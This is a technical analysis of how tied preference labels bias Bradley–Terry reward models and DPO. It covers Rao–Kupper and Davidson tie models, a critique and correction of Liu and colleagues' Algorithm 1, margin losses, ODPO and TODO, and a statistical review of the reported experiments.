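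The argument holds if $\theta$ is about 5, but the range of strengths is not evidence for that value. The tie labels that Liu and colleagues collected from language models suggest a much lower one. Ties are rare at a true strength of 3, but even if every pair had that strength, a Rao–Kupper judge would need only $\theta \approx 1.25$ to match Qwen2-72b's tie rate of 2%. Small strengths would then shrink by about 1% (own calculation). The bias is therefore negligible by these labels, though it would be larger if people declare ties more readily than Qwen2-72b does, which they may well do.

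### A simulation with known rewards

The true rewards behind human data are unknown, so Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with known rewards. They generated a random reward function over sequences of digits from 0 to 3 and used the Rao–Kupper model to label pairs of sequences. They then trained two copies of the same neural network, one using the BT loss with a random winner for each tied pair, and the other using the Rao–Kupper likelihood with the ties recorded. They measured how far each network's preference strengths were from the true ones on average, and reported the difference between the two errors.

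The BT network had the larger error at every setting, by 0.0206 for $\theta = 2$, 0.0237 for $\theta = 5$ and 0.0353 for $\theta = 10$. The direction of the difference and its increase with $\theta$ both agree with the theorem. This is mainly a sanity check, since only the other network was fitting the model that had generated the data.

The sizes of the reported differences fit the theorem less well. According to the formula for $g$, the bias at $\theta = 5$ should be about four times the bias at $\theta = 2$, whatever the true strength, and at $\theta = 10$ it should be six to seven times as large. The reported differences grow by factors of 1.15 and 1.7 (own calculation).

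Liu and colleagues don't report the scale of the rewards, the number of pairs, the number of random seeds or the error of either network on its own, which a reader would need to explain the gap. If the Rao–Kupper network had recovered the true strengths perfectly, the differences for $\theta = 5$ and $\theta = 10$ would both imply an average true strength of about 0.05, which corresponds to a vote of 51 to 49, while the difference for $\theta = 2$ would imply 0.19 (own calculation), so no single scale fits all three. Most likely, the Rao–Kupper network also made errors, and these changed with $\theta$. It is also possible that each setting had its own random reward function, or that a difference of 0.003 is within the noise. The simulation supports the sign of the bias but provides little evidence about its size.

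### Dropped ties and Davidson's judges

Splitting ties has the same average effect as breaking them by coin flip, so the function $g$ also describes the effect WebGPT's treatment of ties would have if judges followed the Rao–Kupper model. InstructGPT's developers dropped ties instead, and some judges may follow Davidson's model. The same method works for the three remaining combinations of judge model and tie treatment. We find the odds in the labels that remain and take the logarithm. The derivations below are my own unless a source is named.

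**Rao–Kupper judges, dropped ties.** Only outright wins remain. Their ratio is the one that breaks the choice axiom, and its logarithm is

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{1+\theta e^{\Delta}}{\theta+e^{\Delta}}$$

When $\Delta$ is positive, the second term is also positive, so the learned strengths are too large. The threshold turns most of the votes for the worse response into ties, and deleting those ties makes the judges look more unanimous than they are. With $\theta = 5$, the 35 wins and 7 losses from the earlier example give odds of about 5 to 1, and a true strength of 1 becomes 1.64. The excess is never more than the threshold, $\log\theta$.

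**Davidson judges, dropped ties.** Davidson's model keeps the choice axiom, so the data left after dropping the ties follow BT exactly, and $\hat\Delta = \Delta$. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, makes the same observation about two chess players in isolation, whose estimated strengths depend on their wins and losses but not their draws. Dropping the ties does increase the random error, because it shrinks the dataset. With $\nu = 2$, it removes two thirds of the verdicts on equal pairs.

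**Davidson judges, split ties.** Half the tie probability goes to each response, which gives

$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{e^{\Delta/2}+\nu}{e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}$$

Edwards derives an equivalent ratio, which is the function $g$ with $\Delta/2$ in place of $\Delta$ and $\nu$ in place of $\kappa$. For large strengths the learned value approaches $\Delta/2 - \log\nu$, so about half of a large strength is lost, and the amount lost has no upper limit. This happens because Davidson's ties remain fairly common even in lopsided pairs, and each one counts as half a vote for the worse response. When $\nu = 1$, the ratio simplifies to $e^{\Delta/2}$ and every strength is exactly halved.

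The table gives the learned strength for a true strength of 1. In each column, $\theta$ and $\nu$ are set so that responses with equal rewards tie equally often in both models. The last column gives the factor for small strengths as a function of that tie rate, $t_0$ (own calculation).

| Judges and treatment of ties | $t_0=1/3$ ($\theta=2$, $\nu=0.5$) | $t_0=1/2$ ($\theta=3$, $\nu=1$) | $t_0=2/3$ ($\theta=5$, $\nu=2$) | Factor for small strengths |
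|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, split or coin flip | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.58 | $1-t_0^2$ |
| Rao–Kupper, dropped | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.64 | $1+t_0$ |
| Davidson, split or coin flip | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 | $1-t_0$ |
| Davidson, dropped | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $1$ |

Splitting ties gives a smaller strength than dropping them under any tie model, because adding the same number of votes to both sides moves the odds towards even. The true strength lies between the two values or at one end, depending on the judges. If they follow Davidson's model, dropping is closer. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, splitting is closer in all three columns, because its error grows with the square of $t_0$, while the error from dropping grows with $t_0$ itself.

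The exact halving at $\nu = 1$ also arises in chess ratings. After each game, the Elo rating system updates the players' ratings by comparing the score with the expected score, counting a draw as half a win. This update is a gradient step on the split-tie BT loss. Elo has no formula for the probability of a draw, so Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, asked which model of draws would make it a maximum-likelihood method. In the model they found, a player wins with probability $\sigma(\hat\Delta)^2$ and draws with probability $2\sigma(\hat\Delta)\sigma(-\hat\Delta)$. This is Davidson's model with $\nu = 1$ and $\hat\Delta$ equal to half of Davidson's strength. In Edwards's interpretation, each game consists of two hidden BT comparisons and is a draw if the players win one each.

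Splitting ties is therefore exactly right, up to a factor of two, for judges who declare ties in half of all comparisons between equal items and follow Davidson's curve for unequal ones. Szczecinski and Djebbi point out that real competitions don't fit this description. In ten seasons of English Premier League football, about a quarter of games were draws, which suggests $\nu \approx 0.35$.

They also tested how much the wrong model mattered. For each season, they rated the teams with the ordinary Elo system and with a version based on Davidson's model with $\nu = 0.35$. They then used each set of ratings to predict the results of the second half of the season, and scored the predictions by the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. For the ordinary ratings they used $\nu = 0.5$ for prediction, because predictions with $\nu = 1$ were particularly poor. The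 scores were all between 0.93 and 1.03, and the two systems never differed by more than 0.03 in a season. In two of the ten seasons the ordinary ratings did slightly better. Ratings learned by counting each draw as half a win were therefore nearly as good for prediction, as long as the prediction step used a sensible draw rate. However, a season has only 380 games, so the comparison could easily miss a modest distortion.

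### How much of a win is a tie?

Dropping a tie and splitting it are the two ends of a scale. A developer could give each response any fraction $c$ of a win, from zero (dropped) to one half (split). For Davidson judges the right fraction is zero. For Rao–Kupper judges it turns out to be $c = 1/(\theta+1)$. Adding that fraction of the tie probability to each win probability gives

$$\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)+\frac{1}{\theta+1}P(y_1\sim y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)+\frac{1}{\theta+1}P(y_1\sim y_2)} = \frac{\theta e^{\Delta}(e^{\Delta}+1)}{\theta(e^{\Delta}+1)} = e^{\Delta}$$

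where the common denominator has already cancelled. BT then recovers the true strength of every pair exactly, close or lopsided (own derivation). With $\theta = 5$, each response should get a sixth of a win. The 35–58–7 vote becomes about 45 to 16.5, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1. To use this a developer has to know which pairs were ties and what $\theta$ is, and neither is known once somebody has forced the choices.

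Some researchers hold that one half is the right fraction by definition, in which case splitting ties causes no bias at all. Edwards defends a version of this view. He gives an example with two records. In one, a player wins 48 games, loses 24 and draws none. In the other, the player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32. Both records have a score of 48 to 24 if draws count as half, but Davidson's model makes the player twice as strong as the opponent in the first and four times as strong in the second. On the reward scale these are strengths of 0.69 and 1.39. Edwards finds it undesirable that the same score should mean different strengths. A long run of draws, on his view, is evidence that the players are close, and Davidson's model ignores it. (Rao and Kupper's model, fitted to the second record, gives 0.93, by own calculation.)

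He recommends defining the ratio of two players' strengths as the ratio of their expected scores, with a draw counted as half a win. In practice, this means first estimating the strengths from the scores alone, which is Bradley–Terry with split ties, and then estimating how often players draw.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for reward models trained on labels with finer scales than a two-way choice. Its only assumption about the labels, which it calls "wisdom of the crowd", is that they are unbiased, meaning that their average over annotators equals the probability that the first response is preferred, whichever scale the annotators used. If that probability follows BT, coding a tie as one half doesn't distort the average. A Rao–Kupper judge violates the assumption. At $\theta = 5$ and a strength of 1, the average label is 0.64, while the same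 judge without a threshold would prefer the better response 73% of the time.

Whether BT "attenuates" a preference depends on what the true preference is. Liu and colleagues take it to be the reward difference behind a judge's perception, before the threshold hides part of it. Edwards takes it to be a number that summarises the contest's outcomes, including ties. Neither definition is wrong, and we can't choose between them using a single pair, because any vote is compatible with both.

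Comparisons among three responses can show which definition of strength fits the data. Differences in BT strength add, so if M beats A by 1 and C beats M by 1, then C beats A by 2. Edwards suggests checking which ratios multiply along such a chain. If the odds among decided votes do, the data support Davidson's definition, and if the score ratios do, they support Edwards's. The same check works for any other fraction $c$, including Rao and Kupper's $1/(\theta+1)$, but it needs data in which labelers judged all three pairs and recorded their ties.

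### Three or more responses

The requirement that strengths add up also exposes a gap in the argument of Liu and colleagues. Their Theorem 4.2, on which Theorem 4.3 rests, states that the BT likelihood is highest at a reward $\hat r$ that matches the coin-flipped vote on every pair of responses to every prompt. The proof takes any other reward $r$ and compares the probabilities the two give to the labels. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

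$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_r}{p_{\hat r}}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_r}{p_{\hat r}}\right] = \log 1 = 0$$

The average on the right is over the labels, which occur with probability $q$. Since $p_{\hat r} = q$ on every pair, the two cancel, leaving the sum of $p_r$ over the two possible winners, which is 1. The proof is correct for any $\hat r$ that matches $q$ on every pair. It doesn't show that such a reward exists (own observation).

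With two responses to a prompt, a BT reward can always match the vote, because the one reward difference can take any value. With three, the reward has two free differences and three votes to match. Take $\theta = 5$ and responses A, M and C with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. Matching the vote between A and M requires a reward difference of $g(1) = 0.58$, and so does matching the vote between M and C. Any BT reward that matches both must put C ahead of A by $0.58 + 0.58 = 1.17$ (added before rounding). But matching the vote between A and C requires a difference of $g(2) = 1.30$, so no BT reward can match all three votes.

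Chen and colleagues state a similar condition for DPO. Their ideal policy has a margin on each pair that depends only on that pair's true preference probability. (Their equation for the margin has an extra factor of $\beta$, which cancels when one derives the margin from the line above it.) DPO gives each response one number and takes the difference as the margin, so its margins must also add up: the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. An ideal policy may therefore not exist when the preferences come from Rao–Kupper judges whose ties are broken by coin flips.

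When no reward matches every vote, maximum likelihood finds a compromise. If labelers compare each pair of A, M and C equally often, BT learns a strength of 0.62 for A–M and M–C and 1.24 for A–C, close to the 0.58 and 1.30 that would match the votes (own calculation). The learned strength of one pair therefore depends on which other pairs are in the dataset and how often each pair appears, which Theorem 4.3 doesn't account for.

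BT still ranks the responses correctly if labelers compare every pair equally often. Edwards reproduces Davidson's proof that, in such a balanced design, the estimated strengths have the same order as the total scores, and notes that the proof also covers BT. Under Rao–Kupper with split ties, a response with a higher true reward has a higher expected score against the other responses, so BT ranks it higher (own derivation). InstructGPT's rankings supplied every pair, so they fit this balanced design except that OpenAI dropped the ties.

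Many datasets are unbalanced. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that in practical ranking problems such as online games, each item may be compared with only some of the others. BT can then get the order wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 0 for A, 1 for M, 1.9 for B and 2 for C, and labelers with $\theta = 5$ compare only A with M, M with C, and A with B. These three comparisons link the four responses without a loop, so BT can match the vote split in each pair exactly. With A set to zero, BT learns the following rewards (own calculation).

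| Response | Compared with | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M, B | 0 | 0 |
| M | A, C | 1 | 0.58 |
| B | A | 1.9 | 1.22 |
| C | M | 2 | 1.17 |

BT ranks B above C, although C is better. The path from A to C has two short steps, and BT underestimates the preference strength of each by 42%. The path from A to B is one long step, whose strength BT underestimates by only 36%. More votes on the same three pairs would make the learned rewards more precise but would not correct the ranking.

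In this example the mistake is small, since labelers who compared B and C directly would split 51 to 49 after the coin flips. Longer chains produce bigger mistakes. Suppose a chain of four comparisons, each between responses whose true rewards differ by 1, leads from A to a response with a true reward of 4. BT assigns that response 2.33. A response with a true reward of 3.25 that labelers compared directly with A gets 2.38 and ranks higher, although it would lose a direct comparison with the first response about 61 to 39.

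Dropping the ties reverses the error for Rao–Kupper judges, exaggerating short steps proportionally more than long ones. With $\theta = 5$, C's two steps of 1 add up to 3.27, while a B with a true reward of 2.05, compared only with A, gets 3.19 and falls behind C. Davidson judges don't cause this error if the developer drops their ties, or if $\nu = 1$ and the developer splits them. The learned reward differences are exactly right in the first case and exactly halved in the second, so they still add up (own derivation).

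A neural reward model doesn't store a separate number for each response, so it won't reproduce these examples exactly. Many datasets also have only one pair per prompt, which leaves no chain within a prompt. But the network uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns from close pairs on one prompt affects the rewards it gives on others. If some qualities of a response mostly show up in close comparisons and others in lopsided ones, labelling ties by coin flip would lead the network to undervalue the qualities from close comparisons relative to the others.

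## Correcting the reward when the dataset has no ties

If ties were broken by coin flip and judges follow the Rao–Kupper model, BT learns $\hat\Delta = g(\Delta)$ for each pair. Because $g$ is strictly increasing, a developer who knows $\theta$ could undo the attenuation without knowing which pairs were tied. Liu and colleagues propose doing this during training with their Algorithm 1, but as printed, the algorithm attenuates the strengths a second time. This error is easy to fix. Estimating $\theta$ is harder, because a dataset without ties contains very little information about it.

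### Algorithm 1, line by line

The algorithm takes a preference dataset without ties, a value of $\theta$ and a reward network. It repeats four steps until the network converges:

1. Compute the current strength $\hat\Delta$ of each pair.
2. Treat $\hat\Delta$ as the output of a fully trained BT model, and solve $g(\Delta^*) = \hat\Delta$ for the true strength $\Delta^*$ that would have produced it.
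3. Subtract the bias $g(\Delta^*)-\Delta^*$ from $\hat\Delta$, and put the result into the BT loss in place of $\hat\Delta$.
4. Take a gradient step on that loss.

Liu and colleagues describe the second step as solving a nonlinear equation. It has an exact solution, because the equation is quadratic in $e^{\Delta^*}$ (own derivation):

$$\Delta^* = g^{-1}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\hat\Delta}{2} + \operatorname{arsinh}\!\left(\kappa \sinh\frac{\hat\Delta}{2}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$$

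The third step adds nothing to the second. Since $\hat\Delta = g(\Delta^*)$, subtracting the bias gives

$$\hat\Delta - \big[g(\Delta^*)-\Delta^*\big] = \Delta^* = g^{-1}(\hat\Delta)$$

So the loss for a pair whose winner currently leads by $\hat\Delta$ is $-\log\sigma\big(g^{-1}(\hat\Delta)\big)$.

In the earlier example, with $\theta = 5$ and a true strength of 1, the coin-flipped vote is 64 to 36. If the network has already reached BT's answer, $\hat\Delta = 0.58$, the second step correctly converts this to 1. But the loss then compares $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ with a vote of 0.64, so the gradient lowers $\hat\Delta$. The loss settles at $\hat\Delta = 0.33$, where $g^{-1}(\hat\Delta) = 0.58$.

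In general, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the vote, $\sigma(g^{-1}(\hat\Delta)) = \sigma(g(\Delta))$. This gives

$$\hat\Delta = g(g(\Delta))$$

The algorithm therefore applies the attenuation twice (own derivation). An implementation could differentiate through the second step or treat the bias as a constant. The choice changes the gradient only by a positive factor, so training stops at the same point either way.

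The reasoning behind the algorithm is sound for a model that has finished training, because the model outputs $g(\Delta)$ and subtracting the bias gives $\Delta$. During training, however, the corrected value goes into a loss that fits it to the attenuated vote. The corrected value therefore converges to $g(\Delta)$, and the network's own output must be even smaller. Liu and colleagues' simulation with known rewards might have exposed this problem, but they did not run Algorithm 1 in it.

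### Two corrections that recover the true strength

One repair is to use $g$ in the loss instead of its inverse. If the network holds a true strength of $\hat\Delta$, the coin-flipped labels should favor the first response with probability $\sigma(g(\hat\Delta))$. Fitting that probability to the labels gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(g(\hat\Delta)\big) = -\log\tfrac12\big[\sigma(\hat\Delta-\alpha)+\sigma(\hat\Delta+\alpha)\big]$$

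This is ordinary maximum likelihood for a Rao–Kupper judge whose ties are missing from the data. The optimum satisfies $g(\hat\Delta) = g(\Delta)$, so $\hat\Delta = \Delta$ (own derivation). In the example, the gradient vanishes at $\hat\Delta = 1$, where the predicted vote is 64 to 36.

This loss is also simpler than Algorithm 1 because it doesn't require solving an equation. Since $g(\hat\Delta)$ is $\hat\Delta$ plus the bias at $\hat\Delta$, the correction adds the bias at the current strength instead of subtracting it.

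The other repair is to train an ordinary BT model and apply $g^{-1}$ to its strengths afterwards. For isolated pairs, this gives the same answer as training with $\sigma(g)$. It works less well when several comparisons share a response, because there may be no BT reward that matches all the votes. For responses A, M and C with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, the fitted BT strengths were 0.62 for A and M, 0.62 for M and C, and 1.24 for A and C. Inverting $g$ turns these into 1.06, 1.06 and 1.93, which are close to the true differences of 1, 1 and 2 but no longer add up (own calculation). They therefore can't be turned into the single reward per response that reinforcement learning needs. Training with $\sigma(g)$ avoids both problems because the true rewards match all the votes, so with enough comparisons it recovers 0, 1 and 2.

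Training with $\sigma(g)$ can also correct a ranking. In the earlier example, BT placed response B above the slightly better C, and nobody had compared the two directly. Applying $g^{-1}$ to the learned difference makes it larger but keeps the wrong sign, whereas training with the $\sigma(g)$ loss on the same three comparisons would recover the right order.

The same method works if the developer dropped the ties instead of forcing a choice, but the loss should then use $\hat\Delta + \log\frac{1+\theta e^{\hat\Delta}}{\theta+e^{\hat\Delta}}$ in place of $g(\hat\Delta)$.

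All of these corrections need the right $\theta$. Suppose a developer assumes $\theta = 5$, but the labelers rarely perceive ties and their true value is 1.25, which roughly matched Qwen2-72b's tie rate earlier. Correcting for ties would then do more harm than ignoring them, because the $\sigma(g)$ loss would inflate small strengths by 78%, while plain BT would be off by about 1% (own calculation).

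### Margin losses

Liu and colleagues call their algorithm a variant of two existing methods, the adaptive margin and DPO with an offset. Both subtract a number $m$ from the winner's lead:

$$-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta - m)$$

With $m = 1$, a winner whose reward is 1 higher than the loser's incurs the same loss as a winner with an equal reward would under BT, so training pushes the two rewards further apart. This only partly resembles Algorithm 1, because a positive margin raises the loss for every winner, while Algorithm 1 raises it only when the network currently ranks the winner below the loser and otherwise lowers it. At $\theta = 5$, Algorithm 1's offset is $-0.42$ when $\hat\Delta = 0.58$, which lowers the loss, and $+0.42$ when $\hat\Delta = -0.58$, which raises it.

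The win term of the Rao–Kupper model has the same form with $m = \alpha$. It is correct for outright wins when the training data also include the ties. If someone uses it alone on coin-flipped labels, it treats every label as a perceived difference larger than the threshold, although in the running example 58 labels in 100 were coin flips. For a pair with vote share $q$, setting the gradient to zero gives

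$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{e^{\hat\Delta}+\theta}{e^{-\hat\Delta}+\theta}$$

The right-hand side is the fraction inside $g$ with $\theta$ in place of $\kappa$, so the log odds have a slope of $2/(1+\theta)$ near zero. The coin-flipped vote has a slope of $4\theta/(1+\theta)^2$ in the true strength. Dividing the second slope by the first gives $2\theta/(1+\theta)$, or $1+t_0$, where $t_0$ is the tie rate at equal rewards (own derivation). At $\theta = 5$, this ratio is 1.67.

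The table compares the losses on coin-flipped labels from Rao–Kupper judges with $\theta = 5$ (own calculation).

| Method | Share of a small strength returned | At $\theta = 5$ | True strength 1 becomes | True strength 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | $1-t_0^2$ | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.15 |
| Algorithm 1 as printed | $(1-t_0^2)^2$ | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Training with $\sigma(g(\hat\Delta))$ | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
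| BT, then $g^{-1}$ | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Fixed margin $\alpha$ | $1+t_0$ | 1.67 | 1.47 | 3.64 |

The BT share is the slope of $g$ at zero, $4\theta/(1+\theta)^2 = 20/36$. Algorithm 1 applies $g$ twice, which squares the slope to $400/1296$. The next two methods cancel $g$, and the fixed margin gives $10/6$.

Developers introduced margins for a different reason, which was that labelers can often say how strongly they prefer a response. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators had to choose one of two responses and then rate their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used larger margins for stronger ratings. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the smaller of two margin settings.

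These ratings also offer some evidence for the coin-flip assumption. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had rated "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. We'd expect roughly this result if annotators often guessed on the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, but the reward model might also have missed small differences that the annotators could see.

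Liu and colleagues cite ten reward models from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). That paper sets its margins using the preference strengths that those models estimate. Adding a margin to all the data improved preference modelling, but a margin alone brought only minor gains on the pairs with the strongest preferences. Neither this method nor Meta's has a tie model, so a gain from changing the loss doesn't by itself show that ties were the problem.

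Margins didn't become standard. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin because the gains diminished as the dataset grew. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the most common practice is still to reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected response.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) derives a margin for DPO from a model of noisy rewards. It adds independent random noise to each reward and shows that the noisy gap exceeds an offset $m$ with probability $\sigma(\hat\Delta-m)$, which is the Rao–Kupper win probability with threshold $m$. But the paper's method, ODPO, has no tie outcome for a gap that falls short of $m$, and the offset varies from pair to pair.

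In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set the offset to the logarithm of the difference between two outside scores, such as a sentiment classifier's scores for two film reviews. A score difference of $d$ gives an offset of $\log d$, which is negative when $d$ is below 1. At the start of DPO training, when $\hat\Delta = 0$, the pair has a gradient of size $d/(1+d)$ instead of the $1/2$ it would have without the offset. A pair whose scores differ by 0.01 gets a gradient of about 0.01, so it hardly affects the model (own calculation). With this offset, ODPO acts as a softer version of dropping near-ties. Amini and colleagues also leave out pairs with exactly equal scores.

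Their results favor ODPO most clearly when the offset contains information that DPO doesn't use. They trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying both the labels and the offsets, and plotted each model's positivity against its divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced between 66% and 100% of the models with the best trade-offs, depending on the size of the dataset. On summarization, where the offsets came from human quality scores, GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summaries to DPO's in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%.

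### Why the labels don't reveal θ

ODPO gets its offsets from scores outside the preference labels. Algorithm 1 also needs an outside source for $\theta$, because forced choices on separate pairs cannot determine it. Each pair has one vote share, and for any $\theta$, some preference strength reproduces that share exactly. If the reward network is flexible enough to give every pair the strength it needs, all values of $\theta$ fit equally well. More labels on the same pairs make the vote shares more precise but don't help choose between values of $\theta$.

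Fitting the Rao–Kupper win term alone would drive $\theta$ to 1, as explained earlier. The $\sigma(g)$ loss avoids this by assigning the tie probability to the coin flips, and the likelihood is then flat in $\theta$.

HH-RLHF provides even less information than this, because one label per pair does not determine the vote share. A real network can't give every pair its own strength, so the likelihood may not be completely flat in $\theta$. But any estimate of $\theta$ would then depend partly on the network's architecture and training, not just on the judges.

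Overlapping comparisons can identify $\theta$. In the earlier example with A, M and C, the strength of preference for C over A must equal the strength for C over M plus the strength for M over A. Labelers whose true $\theta$ is 5 choose M over A in 64.2% of comparisons, C over M in 64.2%, and C over A in 78.5%. The table shows the strengths these votes imply under different values of $\theta$ (own calculation).

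| Assumed $\theta$ | A–M and M–C, each | Sum of the two steps | A–C, from its own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 2.97 | 2.61 |

Of these values, only $\theta = 5$ makes the two steps add up to the direct comparison. However, the best BT fit to the three vote shares misses each by less than one percentage point, so a developer would need roughly 7,000 votes on each pair to reject BT at the 5% level with 80% power (own calculation). Pooling many such triples would help, since they all share one $\theta$.

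Even then, the estimate would depend on the exact shape of the vote curve. Labelers who sometimes click at random, or who disagree about what makes a good answer, would also change that shape, and their effect could be mistaken for ties.

Another option is to show the same pair to the same labeler twice. Suppose the labeler perceives the pair the same way both times, but flips a new coin each time if they see a tie. Labelers who see a difference would then repeat their choice, and labelers who see a tie would switch half the time. The switching rate would be half the tie rate, or 29% for $\theta = 5$ and a true strength of 1 (own derivation). If perception also varied between showings, labelers would switch more often, and the switching rate would no longer measure ties. Labelers who remembered their first answer might simply repeat it, which would hide ties.

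It would be simpler to have annotators relabel a random sample of pairs, with ties allowed, and estimate $\theta$ from the ties they record. Ratings like Llama 2's could also be used to estimate $\theta$ if "negligibly better / unsure" is close enough to a tie.

### Experiments on HH-RLHF

Liu and colleagues chose $\theta$ by accuracy on held-out pairs, without doing any of this. They applied Algorithm 1 to DPO on HH-RLHF with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They trained it for one epoch at each of four values of $\theta$ and measured preference accuracy on the test set. Setting $\theta = 1$ is equivalent to ordinary DPO.

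| $\theta$ | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.604 |
| 10 | 0.596 |

They describe the improvement at $\theta = 5$ as more than 10%. That figure is relative: the accuracy rose by 7.1 percentage points.

If the pairs were isolated and the network fitted them perfectly, the correction could not have changed accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward. BT, Algorithm 1, the $\sigma(g)$ loss and the fixed margin all give a positive strength to the response that won the majority of votes, so all four would get the same pairs right. The gain must therefore come from something else, such as chance, a change in how the network trains, or interactions between pairs.

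Chance is a plausible explanation for the improvement. The paper doesn't state the number of test pairs, but all four accuracies match multiples of 1/240 to four decimal places, corresponding to 128, 134, 145 and 143 correct answers out of 240. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the test set were much larger and 240 had no role in it (own observation). With 240 pairs, the difference between the first and third results is about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and $\theta = 5$ is the best of three values tried. The two models were presumably tested on the same pairs, which could make the comparison more precise, but the paper doesn't give the pair-by-pair results needed to check.

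The baseline is also very weak. Its accuracy of 128 out of 240 is within the range expected from guessing, whereas Llama 2's helpfulness reward model scored 72.0% and 71.0% on the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's data. A small network that has barely begun to learn the task is sensitive to any change in its training.

Algorithm 1 does change the training. For small preference strengths, $g^{-1}(\hat\Delta)$ is close to $1.8\,\hat\Delta$ at $\theta = 5$. Since $\hat\Delta$ is proportional to $\beta$ in DPO, the algorithm is then nearly the same as ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.18$ instead of 0.1. It resembles DPO with $\beta = 0.11$ at $\theta = 2$ and with $\beta = 0.30$ at $\theta = 10$ (own calculation).

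A larger $\beta$ makes the gradients larger at first, but this probably matters little here because Liu and colleagues used the optimizer RMSprop, which divides each gradient by its typical recent size. More importantly, a larger $\beta$ changes the relative weight of different pairs. When the network ranks one pair wrongly by 0.58 and another correctly by 0.58, DPO gives the wrong one 1.8 times as much weight, and Algorithm 1 at $\theta = 5$ gives it 2.7 times as much. Concentrating on mistakes could plausibly raise accuracy, whether or not the data contain ties. Running ordinary DPO with several values of $\beta$ would test this explanation, but they used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout.

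Correcting for ties could improve the ranking only through interactions between pairs, since BT can misorder responses that share comparisons. But the printed algorithm makes such errors more likely. In the example with A, M, B and C, where C has a true reward of 2, BT places B above C if B's true reward is between 1.83 and 2. Algorithm 1 widens this range to between 1.77 and 2 (own calculation). So if their code follows the printed steps, removing the bias can't explain the improvement.

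Liu and colleagues also trained the larger Pythia-2.8B with $\theta = 5$, and asked two language models whether its responses or those of a DPO-trained version were more helpful. The corrected model won 55.8% of the decided comparisons according to Llama3-70b and 53.7% according to Qwen2-72b. These win rates exclude ties, which both judges could declare, and cases where a judge refused to evaluate offensive content. If a third of the verdicts had been ties, counting each as half a win would have lowered the Llama3-70b figure to 53.9% (own calculation).

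The paper calls this result significant but doesn't give the number of comparisons. The first win rate would need about 280 decided comparisons to differ from 50% at the 5% level, and the second about 700 (own calculation). Even a reliable difference would not settle the question of $\beta$, because the comparison is roughly between DPO at $\beta = 0.18$ and DPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

### TODO without tied pairs

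Guo and colleagues designed their method, TODO, for datasets with labelled ties, but they also used it to train models on data without ties. They sampled 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scores the responses, and counted equal scores as ties. In the version with no ties, only the win term $-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta-\alpha)$ remains, so TODO becomes DPO with a constant margin $\alpha$, which is 0.5 in the main experiments.

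The margin raises the gradient of every pair, by 24% when the two rewards are equal and by up to 65% when the winner is far ahead (own calculation). Guo and colleagues argue that this reduces noise from pairs with narrow reward differences, but a larger gradient doesn't separate noisy labels from informative ones. The margin also doesn't recover the true strengths of a Rao–Kupper judge whose ties have been dropped. Dropping the ties multiplies small strengths by $2\theta/(1+\theta)$, and the margin multiplies them again by $(1+\theta)/2$, so they come out $\theta$ times too large, or 65% too large with $\alpha = 0.5$ (own derivation).

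In the main experiments, TODO trained on data without ties did better than DPO. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of ten, Mistral-7B scored 6.74 with TODO and 6.46 with DPO. For Llama 3-8B, the scores were 6.74 and 6.69. Averaged over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3-8B scored 71.0 with TODO and 70.8 with DPO, close to its 71.1 before preference training.

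Mistral-7B's gap on those six tests was much larger, 71.0 against 66.2 for DPO. Most of it seems to come from a poor DPO run, since the model had scored 69.3 before preference training, and DPO reached 70.6 and 70.8 when the training data included some ties.

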